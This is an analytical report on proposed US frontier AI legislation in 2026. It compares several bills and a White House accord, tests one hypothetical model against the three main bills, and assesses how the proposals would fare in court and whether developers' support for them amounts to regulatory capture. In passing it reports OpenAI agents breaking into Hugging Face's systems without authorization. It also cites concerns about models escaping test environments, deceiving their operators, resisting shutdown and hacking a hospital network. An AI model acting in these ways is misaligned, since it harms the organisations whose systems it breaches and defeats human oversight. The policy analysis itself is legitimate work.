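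The accord's main advantage is speed. The White House wanted auditors in place about three months after the signing, while the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would give the largest developers at least a year to hire an assessor.

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, raised the main objection at a conference on 8 October. Each company is under pressure to build more powerful systems before its rivals, so one that puts safety first may fall behind. A voluntary promise leaves that pressure in place, while a law could impose the same delay on every company. Microsoft and Amazon both develop models but were not among the six signatories, which supports his argument.

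### The Super Intelligence Force

In early October the White House unveiled a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence (Hashim and Irwin, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, 2026). The Force later told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). This looks like an attempt to set a deadline for the accord's promise.

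No statute gives the Force authority over developers, and a President can rarely bind private companies without one. Clayton is also Director of National Intelligence, but that office coordinates the intelligence agencies and doesn't regulate businesses. The deadline therefore seems to depend on the companies' consent, and a developer that hired its auditor in February would probably break no law. No federal agency licenses AI auditors, so a company has a lot of freedom to choose one that suits it.

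In practice the companies may feel less free than that, after the export controls on Anthropic's models and the request to OpenAI over GPT-5.6. Hashim and colleagues say the administration's current approach amounts to approval before release. A developer that ignored Clayton's deadline would have to consider whether Commerce might next send a letter about one of its own models.

### Cantwell's framework: binding standards from NIST

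In February, Senator Maria Cantwell sponsored a bill to make CAISI permanent and keep its standards voluntary. The framework she published on 7 October is much stronger. It has six points but no statutory text. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) describes the main points.

NIST would set and update safety standards for frontier models, including open-source ones. The standards would cover loss of control and agents that escape from test environments. Models would get closer review if they had dangerous capabilities or might bypass safety controls by improving themselves. Government and private testers would examine models continuously, and independent auditors would confirm that developers met the standards. A committee aide said national security officials could check whether a model helps design a nuclear or biological weapon, while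 private testers could check whether agents deceive the people running them.

This would be a large change for NIST, because standards are binding in practice if auditors have to confirm compliance. Congress would then have to give NIST rulemaking power or have a regulator, such as the Bureau of Industry and Security, turn NIST's standards into rules. Cantwell left enforcement open. The aide said it might include civil or criminal penalties, with the details to be worked out in negotiations. Her choice matters more than most senators' because she is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee in January.

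### Jayapal's charters and Sanders's ban

On 1 October, Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington state, released a framework called the National AI Charter Act, which would license companies as well as models. Congress would have to approve the right to operate of any company worth $1 billion or more, and a new National AI Charter Authority would approve smaller companies. Charters would have to be approved again every ten years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026).

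Developers would have to prove in isolated government facilities that their high-risk systems were safe, and get federal approval before releasing them. Federal inspectors could directly order a shutdown. Executives would have to certify every quarter, under penalty of perjury, that the company was safe and complied with the law. Other conditions have little to do with catastrophic risk. A company could own AI infrastructure or AI systems but not both, and its board would need a union representative and a public-interest advocate.

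Jayapal compares this to federal oversight of national banks. But an office in the Treasury Department charters those banks without a vote in Congress on each one. Her framework would have Congress approve every large AI company, so a company could lose its right to operate because the Senate did not vote. The framework also doesn't define "AI company", so it is unclear whether a cloud provider or a bank with its own models would need a charter.

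Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed an even stronger bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency existed to protect the public, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The bill's criteria for superintelligence include being able to speed up AI research, get into secured systems without authorization, and keep running when a person tries to shut it down. OpenAI's agents had already done the second at Hugging Face, so the ban might cover existing models if meeting one criterion were enough. Sanders intends to revive the bill in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

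### Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act

Representative Lori Trahan published a revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who introduced the July version with her, did not sponsor the revision. The bill still relies on a new regulator in the Commerce Department and on licensed private assessors (IVOs), and it still has no binding federal safety standards. Hashim and colleagues consider it the least prescriptive of the three main bills.

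The biggest change is to preemption. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the revision, unlike the July version, would preempt only state laws less strict than the federal one. Broadband Breakfast also reported that more protective state laws would stand, citing Trahan's section-by-section summary. California could therefore keep requiring a safety framework from companies too small to fall under the federal duty.

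Courts would still have to decide what counts as stricter. California allows more time than the July version of the FRONTIER Act for reporting most incidents, but it protects whistleblowers, which the July version did not. If a court compares the laws one provision at a time, California would lose its reporting deadline but keep its whistleblower protection. If the court compares them as a whole, either law could count as stricter.

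The revision also expands incident reporting and adds disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement. Officials would learn how much of a company's research its models were doing, but the audits alone would not limit that share.

### The SAFE AI Act

On the same day Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, released an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. They published a discussion draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. (Senator Mark Warner proposed a different bill under the same name in July, in which NIST would lead a process for testing and verifying models.)

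This bill gives the government the most direct role in testing of the three. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies release them or use them internally. Testing before internal use is important because a model can do damage before anyone outside the company can buy it, as the Hugging Face breach showed. Models would have to meet safety standards set by the government, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable when their models did something unintended that harmed a third party.

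The draft would give CAISI itself binding power over developers, which the July version of the FRONTIER Act did not mention. CAISI could require a company to keep "meaningful human oversight" of its research. It could also make the company set and keep to limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow, or on what goes into developing them. Hashim and colleagues interpret these powers as enough to ban fully automated AI research.

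A limit on inputs would be much easier to enforce than a limit on capabilities, which nobody can measure until training is over. CAISI could cap the computing power a company uses for research done by AI systems and check the company's records while the research is under way.

CAISI would need much more money and staff to keep full-time evaluators inside five or six companies. The bill would also combine the roles of tester and regulator, despite the argument that they should stay separate.

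The sponsors have tried to reassure companies and states. In her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Rep. Sara Jacobs said the emergency power was for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" and called the bill "a floor – not a ceiling". The White House had helped stop Utah's frontier AI bill nine months earlier, but Maloy said this bill left room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards.

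Most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost at once. Hashim and colleagues call the delay the bill's biggest problem because AI is advancing so fast. They are right about the risk, but CAISI probably couldn't write good standards much sooner, since rulemaking usually takes a long time. Congress could cover those 18 months by writing some temporary requirements into the statute, as the July version of the FRONTIER Act did for safety frameworks.

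### The MONITOR Act

Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. His September essay, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, had praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies and said that a law should require them everywhere. Hashim and colleagues report that the bill goes further and would create a full licensing regime, in which IVOs would evaluate advanced models and developers would need approval before releasing them.

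Licensing had therefore returned to the Senate three and a half years after Altman asked for it. The objection that it was premature is weaker now that CAISI has completed dozens of evaluations. The administration has shown that it can delay a model without a licensing law. A statute could at least tell companies what they have to prove and give them a way to appeal.

The objection about delay is still as strong, so it matters a great deal whether the regulator must answer by a fixed date. Licensing also gives companies more reason to shop around for a lenient IVO, because the IVO's opinion could determine whether they earn billions of dollars.

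### The three bills compared

| | FRONTIER Act, revised | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main sponsors | Trahan | Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer | Schiff |
| Regulator | new regulator in Commerce | Commerce, with powers for CAISI | new regulator in Commerce |
| Scope of rulemaking | evaluations and transparency, with no binding safety standards | safety standards, human oversight and the pace of development | evaluation and approval of advanced models |
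| Evaluation | by IVOs | by government staff, before internal use and before release | by IVOs, with approval needed before release |
| Power to block | yes, for dangerous models | yes, for unacceptable danger, plus emergency orders | yes, including by refusing approval |
| Penalties | up to $1 million per violation per day in the July version | civil penalties, and liability for harm to third parties | an unapproved model stays off the market |
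| Stricter state laws | survive | survive | survive |

The figure for fines comes from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), which summarized the July bill.

### One model under each bill

Suppose a developer has earned $8 billion and spent $15 billion on AI over the past three years, which puts it in the FRONTIER Act's top tier. It finishes training a model in March. It plans to have the model do AI research inside the company from April and to sell it from 1 June. Assessors find that the model is very good at breaking into computer systems and that its safeguards are poor, but they have no reason to expect an attack soon. Assume for now that each bill is fully in force.

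**Under the FRONTIER Act**, the developer could probably keep to both dates. It would have to disclose the research use and let auditors examine it. If the revision keeps the July rules on assessments, the company would have to publish the IVO's criticism and respond to it, but could still sell the model. The Commerce Secretary could step in only by arguing that the danger was imminent, and it is doubtful that it was on these facts.

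**Under the MONITOR Act**, the developer would need the government's approval to launch on 1 June, and the assessors' report gives officials an obvious reason to refuse. The developer would have to improve the safeguards first. The internal research might still start in April, because the approval that Hashim and colleagues describe is for release.

Under the SAFE AI Act, both dates are in doubt. Government evaluators would test the model before April. If its safeguards fell short of the federal standards, the company would have to fix them before using it. Even after the model passed, CAISI could make the company keep people in charge of the research or limit the computing power it uses.

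Suppose that Congress passed one of these bills on 1 January 2027 and the developer finished its model that March. Most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect until July 2028, so the company could use and sell its model as planned. The July version of the FRONTIER Act gave Commerce 180 days to write its rules, so the deadline would fall after 1 June. The MONITOR Act could stop the launch only if a new regulator had an approval process ready within five months. The three bills might well have the same result for this model. The government could rely only on an emergency order that soon, and this model would probably not justify one.

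The bills differ again if the model later breaks into a hospital's network without being told to. The SAFE AI Act would make the developer liable for the damage. Trahan has put a similar idea into a separate bill, the CLAIM Act, and Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act. Both would let people sue over hacking by AI agents, according to Crowell & Moring.

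California might act before any of these bills takes effect. Wiblin writes in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that Governor Gavin Newsom has recommended letting the state order an emergency shutdown and cap the computing power that companies devote to research by AI systems. The legislature returns on 7 December, and the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to follow through. All three federal bills leave stricter state laws in place, so none of them should block California from acting.

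### Votes, committees and the veto

Any bill introduced in this Congress lapses on 3 January 2027, a month after Schiff introduced his. In September Obernolte still hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote in December on a package of AI bills, as Saxena reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Some Democrats worried that Republicans would use the weeks after the election to push through a bill of their own.

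One candidate was a bill that the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, was negotiating with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), Senate negotiators wanted a federal power to block unsafe models and a duty of care for AI companies, meaning a legal duty to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. In return, they would have overridden state AI laws. Hashim and Irwin thought in October that Thune and Klobuchar were far from a deal.

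The election on 3 November made that trade much less attractive to Democrats. They won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to Lau and colleagues. In one exit poll that Crowell & Moring cite, 56 per cent of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The poll is weak evidence of public support for any particular power over frontier models, because it asked about AI and data centres together and many voters may have been thinking about electricity bills.

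The new majorities can pass a bill in the House without Republican help. In the Senate most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would need four Republicans. That looks achievable, since Hawley has already proposed compulsory testing and other Republicans have backed weaker AI bills. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who wants AI development to slow down, also thinks 60 votes can probably be won.

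Overriding Trump's veto would be much harder, because it takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Even if every Democrat voted to override, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor so far. Wiblin expects Congress could override a veto only after weakening the rules, or after another incident at least as shocking as the Hugging Face attack.

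Smaller measures could avoid a veto. Congress could fund CAISI through a spending bill or the yearly defence bill, both of which are hard for a President to reject. That money could pay for the evaluators the SAFE AI Act would need, but it would not give CAISI the power to make rules. Committees can also use hearings and subpoenas to question companies about their safety tests, which doesn't require Trump's signature. Weaker bills with support in both parties may also pass more easily. One is the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have NIST write guidelines for tracking and controlling AI agents.

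Democrats also have to agree among themselves on who writes the bill. The FRONTIER Act is before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, the AI Kill Switch Act went to Homeland Security, and the Science Committee handles CAISI. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker, has not ruled out a select panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their jurisdictions. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen backed a joint committee on AI, but on 1 December he lost the party leadership election to Chuck Schumer, who has not said whether he wants such a committee. Van Hollen has compared the Senate's pace on AI to a glacier's, according to Omni's *Förnyad vilja att enas om AI-reglering i USA*, a Swedish summary of a New York Times report.

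Members who want to work together can join the new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, though a caucus cannot send a bill to the floor. Beyer chairs it with the Democrat George Whitesides and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, and it already has more than two dozen members.

Obernolte's support would therefore still be valuable, even though he is about to be in the minority. Trahan says they are still talking, but he has not signed on to her changes, and preemption is likely to be one of the hardest issues to settle. His earlier drafts all limited state laws, and Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, says a federal standard has to deal with the "burgeoning patchwork" of state laws. Trahan may lose Democrats who have just won an election and see no reason to weaken California's law if she concedes on preemption, but otherwise she will probably have to look for the 31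 House Republicans without Obernolte.

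## Would the proposed powers survive in court?

A developer facing fines of $10 million a day would have good reason to sue, so almost any law on frontier AI would end up in court. The Supreme Court has settled several rules that such a law would have to satisfy. Any account of how judges would apply them to AI is a prediction, because Congress has never enacted a frontier AI statute. The July version of the FRONTIER Act is a good test case because it combines rulemaking, private assessors, fines, compulsory disclosures and emergency orders.

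### Who decides what the statute means

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended the *Chevron* doctrine, under which judges had since 1984 accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. The case concerned a federal agency that had interpreted a fisheries law as letting it make herring boat owners pay for the observers on board. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, but the Court recognized that Congress may expressly give an agency discretion, for instance to define a term or to do what is "appropriate". A judge then checks that the agency stayed within the limits of the grant and gave good reasons.

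An AI regulator would therefore have much more freedom where Congress had explicitly granted discretion than where it had left a gap. The FRONTIER Act directs the new Under Secretary of Commerce to issue "minimum requirements" for safety frameworks and to update them "as appropriate", and courts would probably respect that grant. But the Act gives the Under Secretary no power to define "loss of control", one of the incidents that developers must report. If a rule counted every escape from a test environment as a loss of control, a developer could ask a judge for a narrower definition, and the judge would not have to accept the Under Secretary's.

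A judge would also have to decide whether the minimum requirements for a framework can include a particular level of safety. Developers could cite the sponsors' summary, from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, which describes the rulemaking authority as "narrow", although a summary is not law. The judge could rule either way. Congress could settle both disputes with two sentences, one letting the Under Secretary define the terms in the Act and one stating that minimum requirements may include specific safeguards.

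The bill's clause on raising the thresholds also contains an avoidable mistake. It refers to lettered subsections of section 2, such as "subsection (l)", but the definitions in that section are numbered. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that some cross-references are broken. Judges often correct obvious slips, and here l, the twelfth letter, evidently means the twelfth definition. Sponsors will probably have to reintroduce the bill in January anyway and can easily fix the mistake then.

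### Why old laws are a weak basis for AI rules

The Environmental Protection Agency had used a little-known part of the Clean Air Act to push electricity generation from coal towards gas and renewables. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court ruled that an agency claiming such an extraordinary power needs "clear congressional authorization", a requirement lawyers call the major questions doctrine.

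The Supreme Court returned to the doctrine in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). President Trump had imposed tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, relying on the words "regulate" and "importation", which are 16 words apart. Six justices held that the Act does not authorize tariffs. By then, importers had paid more than $200 billion, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026).

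Of the six Justices in the majority, only Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett relied on the major questions doctrine. They saw no exception for emergency statutes and gave weight to the fact that no earlier President had used this one for tariffs. Justice Kagan and two others reached the same result by ordinary statutory interpretation. The Regulatory Review now calls the doctrine "more tenuous", while The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Roberts Court Rejects Trump's Tariffs* (2026) counts four separate opinions that embrace it in different ways. The doctrine's future is uncertain, but a government that stretches an old law to cover AI could lose under either approach.

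A challenger to the Commerce Department's June letter to Anthropic, for example, would argue that nobody had used export controls this way before, and that choosing which American models may operate is a decision of huge economic importance. The government could reasonably answer that Congress authorized controls on emerging technology, and that a letter to one company is much narrower than a worldwide tariff. But it would still have to show that using a model counts as exporting it, and a judge who followed Kagan's approach could rule against the government on that point alone.

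IEEPA itself would not be much better. It lets a President "prevent or prohibit" certain exports in an emergency, which might cover a sale to a foreign buyer. But it applies only to property in which a foreign country or national has an interest, so it would be hard to apply to Americans using an American model. The federal disclosure standard that Trump asked the FCC to consider has an even weaker basis, because the FCC may have no authority over AI models.

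A new statute solves most of this problem. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power names the official, the action and the danger that justifies it, so a major questions challenge to it would very probably fail. The Act's less explicit clauses are riskier. One mentions "circumstances mandating corrective action" in a list of rules about private assessors. If the Under Secretary used that phrase to make a developer rebuild its safeguards, the company would quote *Whitman v. American Trucking* (2001), where the Court said that Congress does not "hide elephants in mouseholes", meaning that it does not grant major powers through minor provisions.

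The SAFE AI Act could face the same difficulty, because a judge might hesitate to read general provisions on human oversight and the pace of development as a power to ban fully automated AI research. If Congress wants CAISI to have that power, it should write that CAISI "may prohibit" such research.

### Whether the risk standard guides the agency enough

Congress cannot hand its legislative power to an agency, so it must supply an "intelligible principle" for the agency to follow. The test is easy to pass in practice. The Supreme Court has used it to strike down federal statutes in only two cases, both in 1935.

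The most important recent case is *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Telephone companies pay into a fund that makes service affordable for rural areas, schools and poor households, and the statute sets no maximum for their contributions. The Court upheld this arrangement 6–3. Congress had told the FCC to collect what was "sufficient" for services that met listed criteria, which gave the agency a general policy to follow and a limit on its authority.

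A developer would argue that "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" provides neither, but would almost certainly lose under current law. The FRONTIER Act does not specify whose benefits count or how to compare profits with lives, so the Under Secretary could approve or reject almost any assessor's method. But the policy that a model's benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk is clear enough, and the bill defines that risk with figures for deaths and property damage. In its 1943 broadcasting case, the Court accepted licensing under a vaguer standard, "public interest, convenience, or necessity".

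That might change in the longer term. Three justices dissented in 2025, and in the tariff case Justice Thomas suggested that the limit on delegation rests as much on due process as on Congress's own powers, The Volokh Conspiracy notes. If a majority agreed with him, judges might look hardest at rules that take away property or liberty, such as one that stopped a company from using its own model. Congress could prepare by listing the benefits that count, explaining how to treat very uncertain estimates, and requiring every safeguard worth its cost.

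### Private assessors

The Court has been much more hostile to laws that let private companies regulate each other. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), it struck down a statute that let large coal producers and a majority of miners set wages and hours for the rest of the industry. But a private body may help a government agency if the agency supervises it and makes the final decision. In *Consumers' Research*, the Court applied that rule and upheld the role of the private company that estimates the telephone fund's budget, because the FCC keeps control of the result.

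The IVOs in the FRONTIER Act are mostly helpers of this kind. An IVO proposes its own benchmarks, but the Under Secretary must approve them. A developer must respond to an IVO's report and publish it, but the bill sets no fine for rejecting the recommendations. An IVO that determines a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary decides what to do.

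A developer could still object that a private firm can damage its reputation with a finding that no official has checked. Courts would probably reject this argument because bad publicity from a required report is not regulation. The MONITOR Act is more vulnerable to challenge because it makes release depend on approval. If officials had to refuse approval whenever an IVO objected, that private firm would in effect decide who may sell a model.

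A horse racing law provides a useful precedent for the drafters. In 2020, Congress let a private authority write safety rules for the sport, and the FTC could only check that they were consistent with the statute. The federal appeals court in New Orleans struck the law down in 2022. Congress then allowed the FTC to change the authority's rules, and in 2024 the same court accepted the amended rulemaking provisions. It still objected to the authority's enforcement powers, but the Supreme Court sent that ruling back for reconsideration in 2025.

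An AI bill could copy that amendment by letting a developer appeal an IVO's finding to the Under Secretary, who could overturn it. The office would need its own scientists to judge these appeals well, which is another reason to connect it to CAISI.

### Fines and the right to a jury

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) fined a hedge fund manager, George Jarkesy, and his firm $300,000 for fraud after a hearing before one of its own judges. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Seventh Amendment entitled him to a jury in a federal court, because the fine was a punishment and the claim resembled an old common-law suit for fraud. The Court left in place *Atlas Roofing* (1977), which allowed a federal agency to penalize employers for breaking new workplace safety rules, so agencies can still impose some fines without a jury.

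A frontier AI law would contain duties of both types. A knowingly false statement about a model's dangers looks a lot like fraud, while failing to register with the Under Secretary is a new kind of offence that no common-law court would have recognized. An agency that imposed its own fines would have to argue about which type each duty belonged to.

The FRONTIER Act avoids that argument by sending every fine to court, including the $10,000 a day for operating without a current registration. A jury could then decide whether the developer had broken the law, and the judge could set the amount under *Tull v. United States* (1987). Going to court is slower than having an agency impose the fine, and it depends on attorneys general who may have other priorities. But it is probably the right choice, because a developer with billions at stake would take the constitutional question about agency fines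 to the Supreme Court.

A remaining weakness is that the U.S. House text sets maximum fines but no factors for choosing an amount below them. A company ordered to pay hundreds of millions of dollars could argue that the fine was excessive under the Eighth Amendment. Judges would consider the circumstances anyway, but a large fine would be easier to defend if the Act told them to weigh the harm, the company's intent, its resources and whether it had reported the problem itself.

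### Whether the Secretary may choose the rulemaker

Under the Constitution, the President nominates the most senior officials and the Senate confirms them, but Congress may let a department head appoint "inferior" officers without either step. The FRONTIER Act has the Secretary of Commerce choose the Under Secretary, so the appointment is valid only if this Under Secretary is an inferior officer. However, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that every other Under Secretary of Commerce needs Senate confirmation.

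Opponents would start with *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), in which the Court held that patent judges, who were also appointed by the Commerce Secretary, could not make final decisions that no Senate-confirmed official could review. The Under Secretary would write rules for some of the world's most valuable companies, and nothing in the bill expressly lets the Secretary reject a rule. The bill does give the Secretary the final decision on emergency orders, so a challenger would ask why Congress had not done the same for rules.

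The government has a good reply in *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* (2025). The case concerned a panel of medical experts, appointed by the Health Secretary, whose recommendations determine which preventive services insurers must cover free of charge. The Court held that the panel's members were inferior officers because the Secretary could dismiss them at will and block their recommendations. The Commerce Secretary could presumably dismiss the Under Secretary too, since the bill doesn't restrict dismissal. A court would probably let the Under Secretary issue rules.

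The LessWrong post also notes that the office exists only because of one line in the bill's definitions. The Constitution requires Congress to establish offices by law, and a challenger might argue that a definition doesn't establish one. This argument seems unlikely to succeed. In *Braidwood*, the Court had to piece together the Health Secretary's power of appointment from several laws, whereas this line at least names the office and who fills it.

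Senate confirmation would remove the doubt about the Under Secretary's rank but could leave the job empty for months. Borrowing wording from the AI Security and Innovation Act would be quicker. The substitute text published by the House Science Committee (2026) gives the task of setting up the new centre to the Secretary "acting through" an Under Secretary. If the FRONTIER Act used those words, its rules would legally be the Secretary's own. The change is worth making because a court that found the appointment invalid could throw out every rule the Under Secretary had signed.

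### An independent AI agency after *Trump v. Slaughter*

Supporters of a new AI agency have often hoped to protect it from politics. For decades, Congress protected other agencies by setting them up as commissions whose members the President could dismiss only for misconduct or neglect. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court held 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that this protection was unconstitutional for the FTC. Trump had fired Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic commissioner, because her service was "inconsistent with" his administration's priorities.

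The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), which had upheld the same for-cause removal protection for the FTC. Lower courts had at first applied that precedent broadly to multi-member boards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). Roberts reasoned that the FTC exercises executive power because it issues rules with the force of law, investigates and judges companies, and sues them. He called the power to fill in the details of a statute "executive through and through". The President could therefore almost certainly dismiss the heads of any commission that wrote binding AI rules.

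The Court left a few exceptions open, including one for the Federal Reserve. Bomboy (2026) reports in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* that, on the same day, the Court ruled that the administration had failed to let a Federal Reserve official argue her case before firing her. The Federal Reserve's role in monetary policy has roots in the early national banks, and an AI regulator has no comparable history to rely on.

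A more promising exception is for bodies that have no executive power. Roberts cited an earlier distinction between the power to sue people and powers of "an investigative and informative nature", which can simply assist Congress. So Congress might be able to restrict the removal of members of a board that investigates AI incidents and reports what it finds. It might even be able to protect the director of a CAISI that only tests models, which would prevent a repeat of Collin Burns's removal in April. This is a prediction, and the exception might not cover a body that can demand access to models. Still, there is a constitutional argument, as well as the practical ones, for separating the tester from the regulator.

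If Congress protected an AI regulator anyway, a court would probably strike down the protection and leave the agency in place, as the U.S. Supreme Court has done before. The President would then control powers that Congress had meant to keep from him. Gorsuch agreed with the majority but asked whether Congress would have delegated so much power had it known the President would control it. Legislators who would trust only an independent agency should write more of the safety standard into the statute itself, or provide that the agency's strongest powers lapse if a court removes its protection. The FRONTIER, SAFE AI and MONITOR Acts avoid the issue by placing their regulators in the Commerce Department.

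### Orders issued without notice

Due process usually requires notice and a hearing before the government takes someone's property, but the Supreme Court has long accepted an exception for emergencies. In 1908 it let Chicago officials destroy food they considered rotten and hear the owner's objections later. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981) it upheld immediate closure orders for dangerous mines, partly because operators could ask for temporary relief and get an answer within five days. In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988) it accepted a wait of up to 90 days for a decision on a suspended bank officer.

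The FRONTIER Act's timetable falls within that range, since a developer would get a decision within 30 days of asking for a hearing. The Secretary would also have to share all the information behind the order. That is more than the federal appeals court in Washington required in *Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS* (2014), when it held that a Chinese-owned company ordered to sell its wind farms had a right to see and answer the unclassified evidence. Anthropic, which says it received only verbal evidence in June, could have made a complaint like Ralls's about the export controls.

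The basic procedure would probably survive. A developer's best argument against it is that a month is a long time in this industry, and that no court could pause a provisional order during that time on the ground that the evidence was weak. The Secretary would also be judging their own decision. However, *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975) allows the same body to investigate and decide a case unless there is real evidence of bias, and the danger the Secretary is trying to prevent could be enormous.

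The criminal penalty is much easier to attack. Someone could go to prison for violating a provisional order that expired before any court could review whether the Secretary had good grounds for it. In *United States v. Mendoza-Lopez* (1987), the Court barred prosecutors from basing a conviction on a deportation order when the defendants had been denied any real chance of judicial review. A defendant under the FRONTIER Act would have a similar argument.

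The bill's exception for constitutional claims is also too narrow. It covers only claims that the emergency section itself, or the Secretary's "structure or authority", is unconstitutional, not a company's claim that the Secretary was punishing it for criticizing the government. Such a claim is easy to imagine after Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Courts would probably hear it anyway, because *Webster v. Doe* (1988) requires Congress to be very clear before it bars constitutional claims.

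Congress could fix these problems with little loss of safety. It could let the district court consider within five days whether to pause a provisional order, let defendants challenge the order they broke, and preserve any constitutional claim. The order would stay in force unless a judge found a good reason to pause it.

### Compelled safety disclosures

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make a company speak. *Zauderer* (1985) allows regulators to make a company disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its own services, if the requirement is reasonable and not too burdensome. Courts are much stricter about other compelled statements.

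Technology companies have already used this limit successfully. In 2024, the federal appeals court that covers California blocked a state requirement that online businesses report how their services might expose children to harmful content. Weeks later it ruled for X, which had objected to publishing reports on how it handled hate speech and other disputed categories of content. In both cases the judges thought the state was making companies give opinions on controversial subjects. A frontier developer would argue that the chance of an AI catastrophe is at least as controversial, and it could make that argument against SB 53 and the RAISE Act as well as a federal law.

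The government could answer that a safety report describes what a product can do, while the California cases were about which lawful speech a website should carry. For example, whether a model gave testers working instructions for a nerve agent is a question of fact. Confidential reports to officials raise even fewer concerns, since companies already have to report workplace accidents and many other things. Requirements to report incidents and test results would therefore probably survive. A requirement for companies to report their own estimates of the risk of disaster is less likely to survive, because those estimates depend heavily on judgement.

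The most vulnerable clause in the FRONTIER Act would make a very large developer publish its IVO's report "conspicuously" on its website. If the report was critical, the company would have to display someone else's opinion that its safeguards were inadequate. In 2015 the appeals court in Washington struck down part of an SEC rule that made companies state on their websites that their products had not been found "conflict free", a reference to minerals from the war in Congo. The developer could publish a rebuttal next to the report, which helps the government's case but may not be enough to save the clause.

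The simplest solution is for the Under Secretary to publish the report instead. The IVO already sends the Under Secretary the report, and the public would learn just as much. Congress would have to add this requirement to the bill, because the July text exempts reports held by the Under Secretary from freedom of information requests. Congress could also put test results and risk estimates in separate clauses and add a severability clause, which the bill lacks. A judge who struck down the clause on estimates would then leave the clause on test results in place.

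## Is developers' support for regulation capture or sincere policy?

A frontier AI law could survive every court challenge and still serve the companies it regulates better than the public. Critics have suspected developers of wanting such a law since Sam Altman asked the Senate for licensing in 2023. Outsiders cannot observe a company's motives directly, but they can infer something about them from the rules it requests. A company that wants fewer competitors should ask for different rules from one that wants weak regulation or a safer industry, and there are now more than three years of developers' requests to examine.

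### What counts as capture

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of regulatory capture in 1971. He argued that an industry usually acquires its regulation, and that the government runs it mainly for the industry's benefit. Each company has a lot to gain from a favourable rule, and each member of the public loses too little to organize against it. Established companies may even welcome strict rules, because these can keep new companies out. US airlines are the standard example. Until Congress deregulated them in 1978, the Civil Aeronautics Board decided who could fly which routes and at what fares, and shielded the established airlines from competition.

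Another economist, Bruce Yandle, pointed out in 1983 that such rules often have sincere supporters too. Baptists in the American South campaigned for bans on Sunday alcohol sales because they disapproved of drinking. Bootleggers liked the same bans because legal sellers had to close that day. In AI policy, people who fear a catastrophe are the Baptists, and a leading developer may be the bootlegger, or both if its scientists share that fear and its investors would benefit from having fewer rivals.

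These theories make capture easy to allege, since almost any rule benefits somebody. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a stricter test. They define capture as regulation that industry, by its own "intent and action", consistently or repeatedly directs away from the public interest and towards itself. Anyone who alleges it should:

1. say what the public interest is, in a form that evidence or argument could prove wrong;
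2. show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest;
3. show that the industry deliberately pushed for the move, effectively enough to explain a good part of it.

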